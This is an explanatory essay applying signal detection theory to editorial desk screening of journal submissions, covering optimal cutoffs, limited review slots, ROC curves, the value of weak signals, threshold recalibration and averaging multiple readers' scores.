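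Extra bad submissions can reduce the number of papers worth reviewing. If submissions in the running example rose by 55%, as they did at *Cyberpsychology*, and all 550 extra papers were bad, the best cutoff would rise to +0.12 and the number sent to review would fall from 533 to 492. A promising signal would be weaker evidence that a paper is good, so some papers that deserved review before no longer would. The calculation assumes the extra papers look like the old bad ones. If they look much worse, the editor can reject them easily and has little reason to treat the others differently.

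### A fixed number of review slots

So far we have assumed that the editor can send out as many papers as the error costs justify, but in practice there may not be enough reviewers. In December 2026 the computational biologist Stephen Turner posted *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), which reproduces a letter from a journal that had rejected a manuscript by Turner and several collaborators without review. In the letter, the journal described a dramatic increase in submissions and explained that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months, but was also turning down more review requests than ever.

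Other journals are also finding it harder to recruit reviewers. *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals* (Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at *Family Medicine* accepted 71% of invitations in 2010, 42% in 2025 and 38% in the first months of 2026. An editor there needed about 1.4 invitations to recruit one reviewer in 2010 and about 2.6 in early 2026.

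*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) distinguishes selection under a fixed standard, where the threshold stays the same and the number selected varies, from selection under a fixed capacity, where the threshold moves to keep the number selected constant. A journal with limited slots has a fixed capacity, so its editor should fill the slots with the papers that have the highest signals.

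Say the journal in the running example has 300 slots for its 1,000 submissions. The cutoff has to satisfy

0.2 × [1 − Φ(c − 0.5)] + 0.8 × [1 − Φ(c + 0.5)] = 0.3

which gives c of about +0.25. The two costs don't appear in this equation. Since the editor would like to review 533 papers and can review only 300, making wrongful rejections somewhat more costly wouldn't change which 300 to choose.

The costs do determine what an extra slot is worth. A paper at the new cutoff has a 24% chance of being good, so reviewing it would gain 0.24 × 6 − 0.76 × 1, or about 0.7. An extra slot is therefore worth about 0.7 more than the ordinary cost of a review. If the editor adds 0.7 to the cost of passing any paper, C_A rises to 1.7, C_R falls to 5.3, and the usual formula gives a cutoff of +0.25 without using the limit. To obtain one more review, the editor should be willing to spend up to about 0.7 more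 than a review usually costs.

| Review slots per 1,000 papers | Cutoff | Chance of being good at the cutoff | Extra price of a slot | Good papers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 533 or more | −0.41 | 14% | 0 | 163 |
| 400 | −0.04 | 19% | 0.35 | 141 |
| 300 | +0.25 | 24% | 0.71 | 119 |
| 200 | +0.60 | 31% | 1.19 | 92 |
| 100 | +1.09 | 43% | 1.99 | 55 |

If submissions rose by half, with the same mix of good and bad papers, the 300 slots would amount to 200 per 1,000 submissions. The cutoff would rise to +0.60, and the value of an additional slot would rise to about 1.2.

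*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) generalizes the rule to cases that use different amounts of capacity. The editor should pass a paper when its expected gain from review exceeds the price of a slot times the number of slots it uses. At a price of 0.7, a paper that takes twice the usual reviewing effort, perhaps because it needs specialists from two fields, should pass only if it has at least a 34% chance of being good. This higher threshold may be efficient, but it disadvantages interdisciplinary work, which may already look worse than it is in a quick read.

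Turner's letter doesn't explain how the journal chose which papers to reject, and the method greatly affects the loss. With 300 slots, the best cutoff is +0.25, which gives a total loss of 664. If the editor kept the usual cutoff of −0.405 and chose 300 of the 533 passing papers at random, the loss would be 856. Choosing 300 at random from all 1,000 submissions would raise it to 1,080. Even with the best cutoff, the shortage makes the editor reject 233 papers that would otherwise have gone to review, 44 of them good. For these 233 papers, a letter that mentions only capacity is fairly accurate, since they would have passed in a year with fewer submissions.

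Random rejection has some defenders, though. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* models a lottery in which authors accept a chance of rejection before review, so that reviewers have fewer papers and judge them more accurately. A lottery requires no judgement from the editor. But in that model, science benefits most when only papers below a quality threshold enter the lottery, so the threshold acts somewhat like a cutoff. The model also implies that using a review slot can have a downside even when there is no fixed limit on slots, because each additional paper makes the reviews of the others a little worse.

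Journals partly choose their own limit on review slots. In *Peer Review at Capacity*, an editorial for the *Journal of Complex Networks*, Moreno (2026) argues that reviewers are scarce partly because editors rely repeatedly on a small group of dependable colleagues. If that is right, many journals could add slots by inviting reviewers from outside that group, and the implied value of an extra slot shows how much effort this would be worth.

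A journal could also use a faster but less accurate tool to check the papers that don't get a slot, and approve some of them. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, compares this with rejecting them unread. Rejection keeps weak papers out of the approved group, but it also leaves good papers in the unapproved group, so approval distinguishes a paper less. Which effect is larger depends on how common good work is. The loss function here ignores the second effect, so it may understate the harm that wrongful rejections do to a journal's reputation as a judge of quality.

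### Capping one error instead

Some editors will be unable to say how many bad reviews one good paper is worth. They can instead use Neyman and Pearson's approach, which caps one error rate and minimises the other. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) presents this as an alternative to weighting the errors by cost. The approach is common in medical screening. Huang (2026) points out in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that screening harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to express as precise costs.

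An editor could decide, for example, to reject no more than 10% of good papers. On a normal curve, 10% of the population lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the cutoff is

t = μ_G − 1.28σ

With d = 1, this is 0.78 standard deviations below the midpoint. The editor can set the cutoff without stating C_R, C_A or the share of good papers, and without knowing anything about the bad ones. The distribution of bad papers only affects what share of them goes to review, which is 61% in this case.

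The editor has still chosen a cost ratio, just not explicitly. Any cutoff is the best one for some value of k, and here k = e^(−0.78) = 0.46. Rearranging the definition of k gives the ratio that would justify the cap:

C_R / C_A = (1 − π) / (πk)

With 20% good papers, this comes to 8.7. An editor who insists on the 10% cap is therefore acting as if one good paper were worth 8.7 wasted reviews. The same calculation for other caps gives:

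| Cap on good papers rejected | Bad papers passed | Implied C_R/C_A if 20% are good | Implied C_R/C_A if 10% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 25 | 56 |
| 5% | 74% | 13 | 28 |
| 10% | 61% | 8.7 | 20 |
| 20% | 44% | 5.6 | 13 |
| 30% | 32% | 4.1 | 9.2 |

The last two columns show the main weakness of a cap. When the share of good papers falls from 20% to 10%, the capped cutoff doesn't change, and the implied value of a good paper more than doubles without any decision by the editor. With the 10% cap, the journal would send about 550 of 900 bad papers to review, compared with 164 under the cutoff based on costs of 6 and 1. A cap suits a journal that has promised authors a certain standard of treatment, but is a poor choice for one whose submissions are changing quickly.

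Unlike a cap on an error rate, a limit on the risk of a single decision implies the same cost ratio whatever the share of good papers. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows this equivalence for factories deciding whether to approve a manufacturing process. Approving a process only if its chance of falling short is at most α is equivalent to stating a cost ratio λ, the cost of a wrongful approval divided by the cost of a wrongful rejection, with α = 1/(1 + λ). In the running example, λ is 1/6 and α is 6/7, so the editor sends a paper to review if the chance that it is bad is at most 86%. This is the break-even rule, stated in terms of bad papers instead of good ones.

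A cap is also hard to guarantee, because the editor has to estimate the good papers' curve from a sample. Huang shows that if a cutoff converges to the ideal one as data accumulate, it can't be guaranteed to stay within the cap in a finite sample. If the editor also uses the same data to choose how to combine several measurements into one score, the cutoff misses the target on average, because the score fits the sample better than it fits new cases.

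Even with a single ready-made score, a cutoff estimated from a sample of papers can be too high or too low by chance. Suppose an editor has the scores of 50 papers known to be good and puts the cutoff at the fifth-lowest. The true share of good papers below that cutoff would average about 10%, but would often be four percentage points higher or lower. To be 95% sure of rejecting no more than 10% of good papers, the editor would have to use the second-lowest score, which on average rejects only about 4% of them and lets through more than three-quarters of the bad ones.

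## How separation limits what any cutoff can achieve

At a separation of d = 1, the best cutoff in the running example still leaves a loss of 589 on 1,000 papers. The editor can reduce that loss only by getting a signal that separates good papers from bad ones more clearly. How much a clearer signal helps depends on how good the signal already is, and the first small improvements to a useless signal barely reduce the loss.

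### The smallest loss

If we measure from the midpoint in standard deviations, the good papers' mean is at d/2 and the bad papers' mean is at −d/2. Putting the best cutoff, c* = ln k / d, into the loss function gives the smallest expected loss per submission:

L*(d) = πC_R Φ(c* − d/2) + (1 − π)C_A Φ(−c* − d/2)

As before, the first term is the loss from wrongful rejections and the second is the loss from wrongful passes. The two Φ values are the shares of good papers rejected and of bad papers passed. For the running example, the formula gives:

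| Separation d | Smallest loss per submission | Saving on 1,000 papers, compared with passing all | Share of a perfect screen's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 57 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.589 | 211 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 0.437 | 363 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.308 | 492 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.130 | 670 | 84% |

When d = 0, the two curves coincide, so the signal carries no information about quality. The best policy is then to treat all papers alike, and the loss is the smaller of πC_R (reject everything) and (1 − π)C_A (pass everything). Here the losses are 1.2 and 0.8, so the editor should pass everything. If only 10% of submissions were good, the losses would be 0.6 and 0.9, and the editor would do best to reject everything.

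When d is large, c* is close to the midpoint and both errors come from the thin tails of the curves. The loss then falls roughly in proportion to e^(−d²/8)/d, from 0.130 at d = 3 to 0.044 at d = 4 and 0.012 at d = 5. But a quick read is unlikely to produce a d that large. The editor needs a separation of about 1.6 to achieve half of a perfect screen's saving, and about 3.5 to achieve 90% of it.

### The ROC curve

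Every cutoff passes a share H of the good papers and a share F of the bad ones. Plotting H against F for all possible cutoffs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Engineers use this curve to assess inspections for cracks and other flaws. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, trace it with one point for each threshold on the measured signal.

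The curve starts at the bottom left, where the editor rejects every paper, and ends at the top right, where the editor passes every paper. If the signal is useless, the curve is the diagonal between those corners, because any cutoff passes the same share of good and bad papers. As the separation grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the editor would pass every good paper and no bad ones.

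A small drop in the cutoff raises H in proportion to the height of the good papers' curve at that point, and F in proportion to the height of the bad papers' curve. The slope of the ROC curve is therefore the likelihood ratio, and at the best cutoff it equals k. In the running example with d = 1, the best point is F = 0.46 and H = 0.82, where the slope is 2/3.

The loss is πC_R(1 − H) + (1 − π)C_A F, so all the points with a given loss lie on a straight line of slope k, and higher lines have smaller losses. Geometrically, the best cutoff is the point where the curve touches the highest line it reaches.

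The line through the top right corner contains every result exactly as good as passing everything. In the running example, its equation is H = 1/3 + (2/3)F, so a screen that passes half of the bad papers must pass more than two-thirds of the good ones to be worth using. An editor with estimates of H and F can check whether a screen is above this line without assuming normal curves.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good paper has a higher signal than a randomly chosen bad one. When both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two such signals is normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

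AUC = Φ(d/√2)

A separation of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.64, a separation of 1 to 0.76, 2 to 0.92 and 3 to 0.98. The separation for a given AUC is d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the running example, a screen with an AUC of 0.76 achieves only about a quarter of the saving from a perfect screen.

An AUC also depends on the papers used to measure it. Bismut and Straub took one hypothetical inspection method, varied only the mix of flaw sizes in the trial, and got clearly different ROC curves, because large flaws are easier to tell from sound material than borderline ones. Similarly, a screen tested on prize-winning papers and obviously bad ones will have a higher AUC than it would on a journal's actual submissions.

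### What a slightly better signal is worth

Suppose that the separation grows by a tiny amount while the cutoff stays where it is relative to the midpoint. The good papers' curve moves up by half of that amount and the bad papers' curve moves down by half. Both error rates fall, and the loss changes at the rate

−½πC_R φ(c* − d/2) − ½(1 − π)C_A φ(c* + d/2)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The rule for the best cutoff makes the two terms equal, so they add up to

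dL*/dd = −πC_R φ(c* − d/2)

The editor would also adjust the cutoff, but a small adjustment has almost no effect on the loss because the loss curve is flat at its minimum.

In the running example with d = 1, this rate is −0.32, so raising the separation from 1 to 1.1 saves about 32 units on 1,000 papers, or 0.03 per paper. A review costs 0.8, so the editor could spend up to about 4% of the cost of a review on each paper to get this improvement.

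A small increase in the separation d helps most when d = √(2|ln k|), which is 0.90 here. It helps less at high separations because few errors remain to be removed. Unless k = 1, the benefit also shrinks towards zero at very low separations, because c* = ln k / d moves far into the tails, where the normal curve is close to zero.

At d = 0.1, the best cutoff is about four standard deviations below the midpoint. The editor rejects roughly one paper in 40,000, and the expected saving on 1,000 papers is less than 0.001 units. At d = 0.2, the editor rejects an average of 21.6 bad papers and 3.34 good ones. Since each good paper counts six times as much, the loss from rejecting good papers nearly cancels the gain from rejecting bad ones, and the saving is only 1.5 units.

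A weak signal rarely changes the decision. Before reading a paper, the editor thinks it has a 20% chance of being good, and would pass any paper with a chance above 14%. When the separation d is 0.1, even a paper whose signal falls two standard deviations below the midpoint between the two means has a 17% chance, so the editor passes it, as they would have done without reading it.

When k = 1, the share of good papers equals the break-even probability. An editor with no signal is then indifferent between rejecting and passing, so any evidence is enough to decide the choice. If a wrongful rejection cost 4 instead of 6, k would be 1, and a signal with d = 0.1 would save 32 units on 1,000 papers.

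### Radner and Stiglitz on small amounts of information

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind: under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and its conditions. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning that the signal is unrelated to the truth. The original theorem assumes that

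- there are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many possible signals
- the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly with θ at θ = 0
- some optimal decision rule approaches, as θ shrinks to zero, a rule that takes the same action whatever the signal.

The proof uses the fact that a little information makes some signals more likely and others less likely in each state, and that these changes add up to zero. If all the signals lead to the same action, shifting probability between them has no effect on the outcome.

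The original theorem doesn't cover the editor's signal, which can take infinitely many values, but Chade and Schlee extend the result to continuous signals. Their smoothness conditions hold for a signal equal to θ times the true state plus normal noise, and the editor's signal has this form with θ = d. Their condition on decisions also holds if k isn't 1, because the best cutoff eventually moves past any given signal value as d approaches 0. If k = 1, the cutoff stays at the midpoint however weak the signal is, so the rule never converges to a single action and the theorem doesn't apply.

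De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, call these two kinds of decision maker "confident" and "undecided". They consider someone who gets normally distributed evidence by watching a noisy process for a short time. As that time shrinks to zero, the value of the evidence per unit of time falls to zero for a confident observer. For an undecided observer it grows without limit, because separation grows with the square root of time and so rises steeply at the start.

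The same calculation applies to reading time. Suppose each minute an editor spends on a paper provides an independent piece of evidence with a separation of 0.2. Then n minutes provide a separation of 0.2√n, because averaging reduces the noise. The table gives the saving over 1,000 papers from each extra minute per paper.

| Minute | Running example (k = 2/3) | If a wrongful rejection costs 4 (k = 1) |
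|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 64 |
| Second | 7.8 | 26 |
| Third | 10.7 | 20 |
| Fourth | 11.4 | 17 |

In the running example, the extra saving peaks around the fourth or fifth minute and then declines. In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) find the same pattern for a choice between two states: the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. They also find that as the price of information rises, demand for it drops suddenly to zero rather than shrinking gradually.

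A very short look may therefore be worse for the editor than none. The average saving per minute peaks at about ten minutes, at 9.5 units per 1,000 papers. If a minute on every paper costs more than that, the editor should pass all the papers unread. If it costs slightly less, the editor should spend about ten minutes on each. These numbers are only illustrative, because real minutes of reading aren't independent and the editor may well learn more in the first than in the tenth.

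The value of information can follow a different pattern when a decision has more than two options. In *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013) study someone who estimates a quantity and whose loss is the square of the error. When the quantity and the signals are normally distributed, each further signal is worth less than the one before. An editor who had to predict a paper's eventual review score would therefore gain most from the first signal, since even weak evidence would shift the prediction a little. An editor who can only reject a paper or pass it can't make such small adjustments.

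### Weak signals that are worth having

The theorem depends on how one measures the amount of information, as Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far a signal moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the decision maker gets the most useful signal of each size. The marginal value of information at zero is then always positive. If the decision maker gets the least useful signal of each size instead, it is almost always zero.

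Both cases can arise at a journal. An automatic check might detect an unmistakable fault, such as an invented reference, in 1% of bad papers and never flag a good one. It would be no help in judging the vast majority of submissions, and its AUC would be only 0.505. But in the running example it would remove eight bad papers and no good ones, which saves 8 units. A check that caught 2% would save 16. A normal signal with the same AUC of 0.505 would have a separation of about 0.02 and would save practically nothing.

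The check is decisive about a few papers, whereas a weak normal signal gives a little information about every paper. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which a rare signal reveals the truth and even a small amount of information is valuable. So the warning about weak signals applies to vague overall impressions, and an editor shouldn't dismiss a narrow but reliable check because of its low AUC.

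### The cost of a badly set cutoff

An editor must use the best cutoff to get the smallest loss. One simpler rule puts the cutoff halfway between the two means, and another puts it at the mean of the good papers. The table compares their losses per submission in the running example.

| Separation d | Best cutoff | Midpoint | Mean of the good papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.803 | 0.847 |
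| 1 | 0.589 | 0.617 | 0.727 |
| 1.5 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.134 | 0.601 |

At d = 1, the midpoint cutoff has an error cost of 0.617, against a minimum of 0.589, so it misses about an eighth of the possible reduction from passing everything. At d = 0.5, its error cost is 0.803, slightly worse than the 0.800 from passing everything, even though the signal still contains information. The midpoint is worse than no screening whenever d is below about 0.51.

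When the separation d is 0.5, correcting the cutoff saves 59 units per 1,000 papers. Raising d to 0.7 saves about as much if the best cutoff is used at both levels. Moving the cutoff requires no extra resources, so an editor with a weak signal should check it before investing in a better screen.

With a strong signal, the midpoint is nearly optimal, but a cutoff that is too strict can still waste most of the signal's benefit. A cutoff at the good papers' mean always rejects half of the good papers, so its loss is at least 0.6 however strong the signal is. At d = 3 its loss is 0.601, which is higher than the best cutoff's loss at d = 1.

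Bismut and Straub give an engineering example of the same mistake. An inspector measures a structure and must decide whether to repair it. A repair costs 1 and a failure costs 800. Without an inspection, the best choice is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 0.94. An inspection with the best threshold reduces this to 0.65, a saving of 0.29. A threshold nearly twice as high saves only 0.24, about a sixth less. They note that users often get such thresholds ready-made. In aviation, a common standard requires a 90% chance of detecting a crack of critical size, whatever a missed crack or an unnecessary repair would cost.

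## How the best cutoff moves as the signal improves

An editor who gets a better signal has to move the cutoff to benefit fully from it. The best cutoff is c* = ln k / d, where k is the weighted odds and d is the separation between the two means. A better signal raises d but doesn't change k, which depends only on the share of good papers and the two error costs. The best cutoff therefore moves towards the midpoint between the two means.

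### The standard stays where it is

In the running example k is 2/3, so the editor leans towards passing papers. The best cutoff lies below the midpoint and rises towards it as the signal improves. If only 10% of submissions were good, k would be 1.5, and the best cutoff would lie above the midpoint and fall towards it. At k = 1 it stays at the midpoint however good the signal is. Psychologists call the curve of best cutoffs against d the "line of optimal response", and *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* uses it to assess monkeys' choices.

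Only an extreme score should change the editor's mind when the signal is weak, but a moderately bad score is enough when the signal is strong. The break-even probability p* is 1/7 in both cases.

What changes is how much a given score says about a paper. Take a paper whose signal is 0.405 standard deviations below the midpoint. Its chance of being good is 17% when d = 0.5, 14% when d = 1, 10% when d = 2 and 7% when d = 3. An editor with a better signal who starts rejecting such papers hasn't become stricter. (All this assumes that every error of a given kind costs the same. If the stakes are proportional to how good or bad a paper is, the movement can reverse.)

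People who set a cutoff by feel tend to keep it too close to the midpoint. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed an experiment in which people heard a tone and said whether it was high or low. Correctly identifying the high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying the low one. The separation was about 3.5 standard deviations, so the best criterion was 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint, on the side that favours answering "high". Healthy participants averaged only 0.13 on that side, and anxious participants were slightly on the other side. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, also report that people don't easily adapt their criterion to payoffs. If editors have the same habit, it will hurt them most when the signal is weak, because the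 best cutoff is then furthest from the midpoint.

### Rejection rates can rise and then fall

Improving the signal does not always protect good papers at first, and the overall rejection rate can change direction as the signal improves. The table gives the results of using the best cutoff at each separation.

| Separation d | Good papers rejected, if 20% are good | All papers rejected, if 20% are good | Good papers rejected, if 10% are good | All papers rejected, if 10% are good |
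|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 26% | 71% | 84% |
| 1 | 18% | 47% | 46% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 58% | 32% | 79% |
| 2 | 11% | 65% | 21% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | 74% | 9% | 86% |
| Perfect signal | 0% | 80% | 0% | 90% |

In the running example, an editor with no signal passes every paper and so rejects no good ones. With a weak signal, the editor rejects the worst-looking submissions, some of which are good. As the signal improves, the editor rejects more papers, including, for a while, more good ones. The editor starts rejecting fewer good papers only when the signal is clear enough to place most of them well above the cutoff.

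The best cutoff lies d/2 + |ln k|/d standard deviations below the mean of the good papers. As d increases from a small value, this distance first shrinks quickly because the second term dominates, then grows as the first term takes over. The distance is smallest at d = √(2|ln k|), or 0.90, where the best cutoff is at the mean of the bad papers and the editor rejects 18.4% of the good ones.

The journal still gains from every improvement in the signal. As d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the editor rejects about 8 more good papers per 1,000 submissions, which costs 47 units, but spares reviewers another 170 bad ones. Those 8 good papers would have done better with a noisier signal. Total rejections keep rising towards 80% of submissions, which is the share that are bad.

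When only 10% of submissions are good, an editor with no signal rejects everything, because a 10% chance of being good is below 1/7. With a weak signal, the editor keeps the few most promising papers. With a somewhat better one, the editor keeps more, including bad papers that look promising, and total rejections fall to 78% near d = 1. As the signal improves further, the editor recognises more of the bad papers among the promising ones, and total rejections climb towards 90%.

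We can also see this from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a more informative signal spreads a decision maker's beliefs further apart without changing their average (Liang, 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*). With no signal, every paper in the running example has a 20% chance of being good. A better signal raises that chance for some papers and lowers it for others, and a perfect signal raises it to 100% for a fifth of the papers and lowers it to zero for the rest. The average stays at 20%, and the editor rejects any paper whose chance is below 1/7. When the average is above 1/7, the chances must spread somewhat before any paper falls below 1/7. If the average is 10%, every paper starts below 1/7, and spreading lifts some above it.

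A change in the rejection rate is therefore poor evidence about whether screening has improved. Künzli and colleagues asked their three editors to reconsider certain papers after hearing other opinions. The rejection rate rose from 47% to 57% for one editor and from 60% to 67% for another, and stayed at 80% for the third. They suggest that the second opinions helped the editors choose papers for review more accurately. That may be so, but better information could also have lowered the rates, and the rates could have risen just because the editors became more cautious.

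Breast cancer screening also shows no consistent pattern. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from 2026, compares how often programmes with and without AI recalled women for further tests. Recalls fell by about a fifth in a Danish programme, rose by 13% in a Spanish one and barely changed in several others. The review attributes the differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between readers, rather than to the algorithm.

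### Resetting the cutoff after an upgrade

On the 100-point scale used earlier, bad papers average 50, good papers average 60, the standard deviation is 10, and the best cutoff is 50.9. Suppose the journal improves its screening so that the standard deviation falls to 5 while the means stay the same. The separation then rises from 1 to 2, and the best cutoff rises to 54.0.

| | Good papers rejected | Bad papers passed | Sent to review | Loss per submission |
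|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, cutoff 50.9 | 37 | 370 | 533 | 0.589 |
| After the upgrade, cutoff still 50.9 | 7 | 340 | 533 | 0.382 |
| After the upgrade, cutoff reset to 54.0 | 23 | 170 | 347 | 0.308 |

An editor who leaves the cutoff alone gets about three-quarters of the possible improvement. The old cutoff of 50.9 is now too lenient, because a paper with that score has only a 5% chance of being good. Raising the cutoff to get the rest of the improvement means rejecting 16 more good papers but spares reviewers 170 bad ones.

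An editor who monitored only the rejection rate would wrongly conclude that nothing needed changing, because 533 papers go to review both before and after the upgrade. After the upgrade, 30 more good papers pass and 30 fewer bad ones do. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers in this example.

The problem is easier to see in hospitals that use AI to read mammograms. De Vries and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* that a threshold fixed in advance would have recalled 48.3% of women. Recalibrating the threshold lowered this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, so each software version needed its own threshold.

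In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience at 12 sites in London. They had set the threshold using scans from several years earlier. On new scans, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they made the threshold stricter, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI separated cancers from normal scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods.

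In both studies, the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Such a shift quickly shows up in the recall rate, but a reduction in noise may not show up there at all. A journal that changes its screening method should therefore use the new method to score some past papers with known outcomes, and find the score at which about one paper in seven is good.

### Adding readers

Halving the noise is a big improvement, and averaging the scores of four readers would achieve it if their errors were unrelated. Readers' errors are usually related, though, because a clumsy abstract or an unfashionable topic can put several people off the same good paper.

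Suppose that n readers score each paper, that each of them alone would have a separation of d, and that the errors of any two of them correlate at r. Averaging their scores leaves the two means where they are and reduces the variance from σ² to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The separation of the average is therefore

d√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

When readers' errors are unrelated (r = 0), the separation grows with the square root of n, and when r = 1 the extra readers add nothing. For three readers with r = 0.3, the multiplier is √(3/1.6), or 1.37. As n grows, the separation approaches a ceiling of d/√r, which is 1.83 when d = 1 and r = 0.3. Averaging can't remove the errors readers share, so no number of such readers can halve the noise or provide more information than 1/r, or 3.3, independent readers.

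| Readers per paper (r = 0.3) | Separation | Smallest loss per submission | Saving on 1,000 papers from the last reader added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.589 | |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.514 | 75 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.475 | 39 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 0.451 | 24 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.435 | 16 |
| No limit | 1.83 | 0.350 | |

Averaging three readers instead of using one saves 114 units on 1,000 papers. It would save 215 if their errors were unrelated. Averaging also improves the signal, so the best cutoff changes. On the 100-point scale, the best cutoff for the average of three readers is 52.8, and an editor who kept it at 50.9 would lose about 13 of the 114 units.

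The readers should report scores and not just verdicts. In one of Liang's exercises, a second verdict adds nothing. Two states are equally likely, and each verdict is right three times out of four. If the two verdicts agree, the decision maker does what the first alone would have recommended. If they disagree, the odds are even again and both choices are equally good. This is an extreme case, and voting, as at the AI conference IJCAI, can still help when there are more screeners. But an average score reflects whether readers found a paper hopeless or borderline, which a vote doesn't record.

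Even a coarser rating scale can noticeably reduce the accuracy of selection. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied first-round ratings at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They simulated which papers would be accepted and counted how many of those were truly in the top 32% by quality. Between 2026 and 2027, the rating scale went from six levels to four, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The coarser scale lowered the share of correct selections by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points, not much less than the 2.5 to 3.1 points from having fewer reviews.

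### How far readers share their errors

A journal can easily measure how strongly two readers' scores correlate, but that isn't r. Scores also correlate because both readers respond to the paper's real quality. In the two-curve model, the correlation of scores across all papers is

(π(1 − π)d² + r) / (π(1 − π)d² + 1)

With 20% good papers and d = 1, an error correlation of 0.3 would produce a score correlation of 0.40.

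Human readers rarely agree that well. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that two readings of the same ICLR paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest parallel to a desk screen. At a 2023 conference on computational neuroscience, authors scored one another's short abstracts, and two readers' scores correlated at only 0.16. If d were 1, the error correlations in these three cases would be about 0.15, 0.06 and 0.03. An error correlation of 0.3 would then be too high, and extra readers would help more than the table suggests.

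But the same figures could come from readers who detect little of a paper's quality and share more of their errors. A score correlation of 0.19 is compatible with any r from 0 to 0.19, depending on d. Arbuzov and colleagues define quality as whatever reviewers of a paper share, and acknowledge that a shared judgment may be wrong. To separate quality from shared error, a journal would need independent evidence of which papers were good.

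For the same reason, high agreement can come from seeing a paper's quality clearly or from sharing the same habits. Zahorodnii and colleagues found that the correlation between ICLR reviewers rose from 0.24 among those with low confidence to 0.49 among the most confident, who were a tenth of the total. Perhaps the confident reviewers knew the subject and saw more of the paper's quality. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports the same correlation, 0.49, between two AI reviewers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of 60 papers. These two may agree because they share habits. If d were 1, a score correlation of 0.49 would imply r = 0.41 and a ceiling of 1.56 on the separation. The AI scores correlated much less with human ones, at 0.26 and 0.12, so pairing a model with a person may add more than pairing two models.

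Discussion between readers raises agreement too, without necessarily adding information. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how ICLR reviewers change their scores after seeing the authors' reply and the other reviews, but gave the simulated reviewers no new information about the papers. Agreement rose, while the share of correct selections for 2025 fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can correct mistakes, which the simulation leaves out. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed 882 papers. The committees' average scores correlated 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. An editor who wants several opinions should collect the scores before the readers talk.

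### When another reading is worth its cost

Whether to add a reader depends on the cost of a reading. Reiter gives 10 to 15 minutes for judging a paper's content at the desk, and Arbuzov and colleagues allow three hours for a full review. If a paper gets three reviews, and those nine hours account for the whole review cost of 0.8, a 15-minute reading costs about 0.022 units, or 22 for 1,000 papers. The table shows that a second and a third reader are then clearly worth adding, and a fourth only just is. If an editor's time is worth twice as much as a reviewer's, only the second reader is worth adding.

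Extra full reviews are much harder to justify. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that returning to 3.9 reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or fifty working years, and would raise the share of correct selections only from 58.5% to 60.8%. Each additional correct selection would take roughly 110 reviews, or 330 hours of work.

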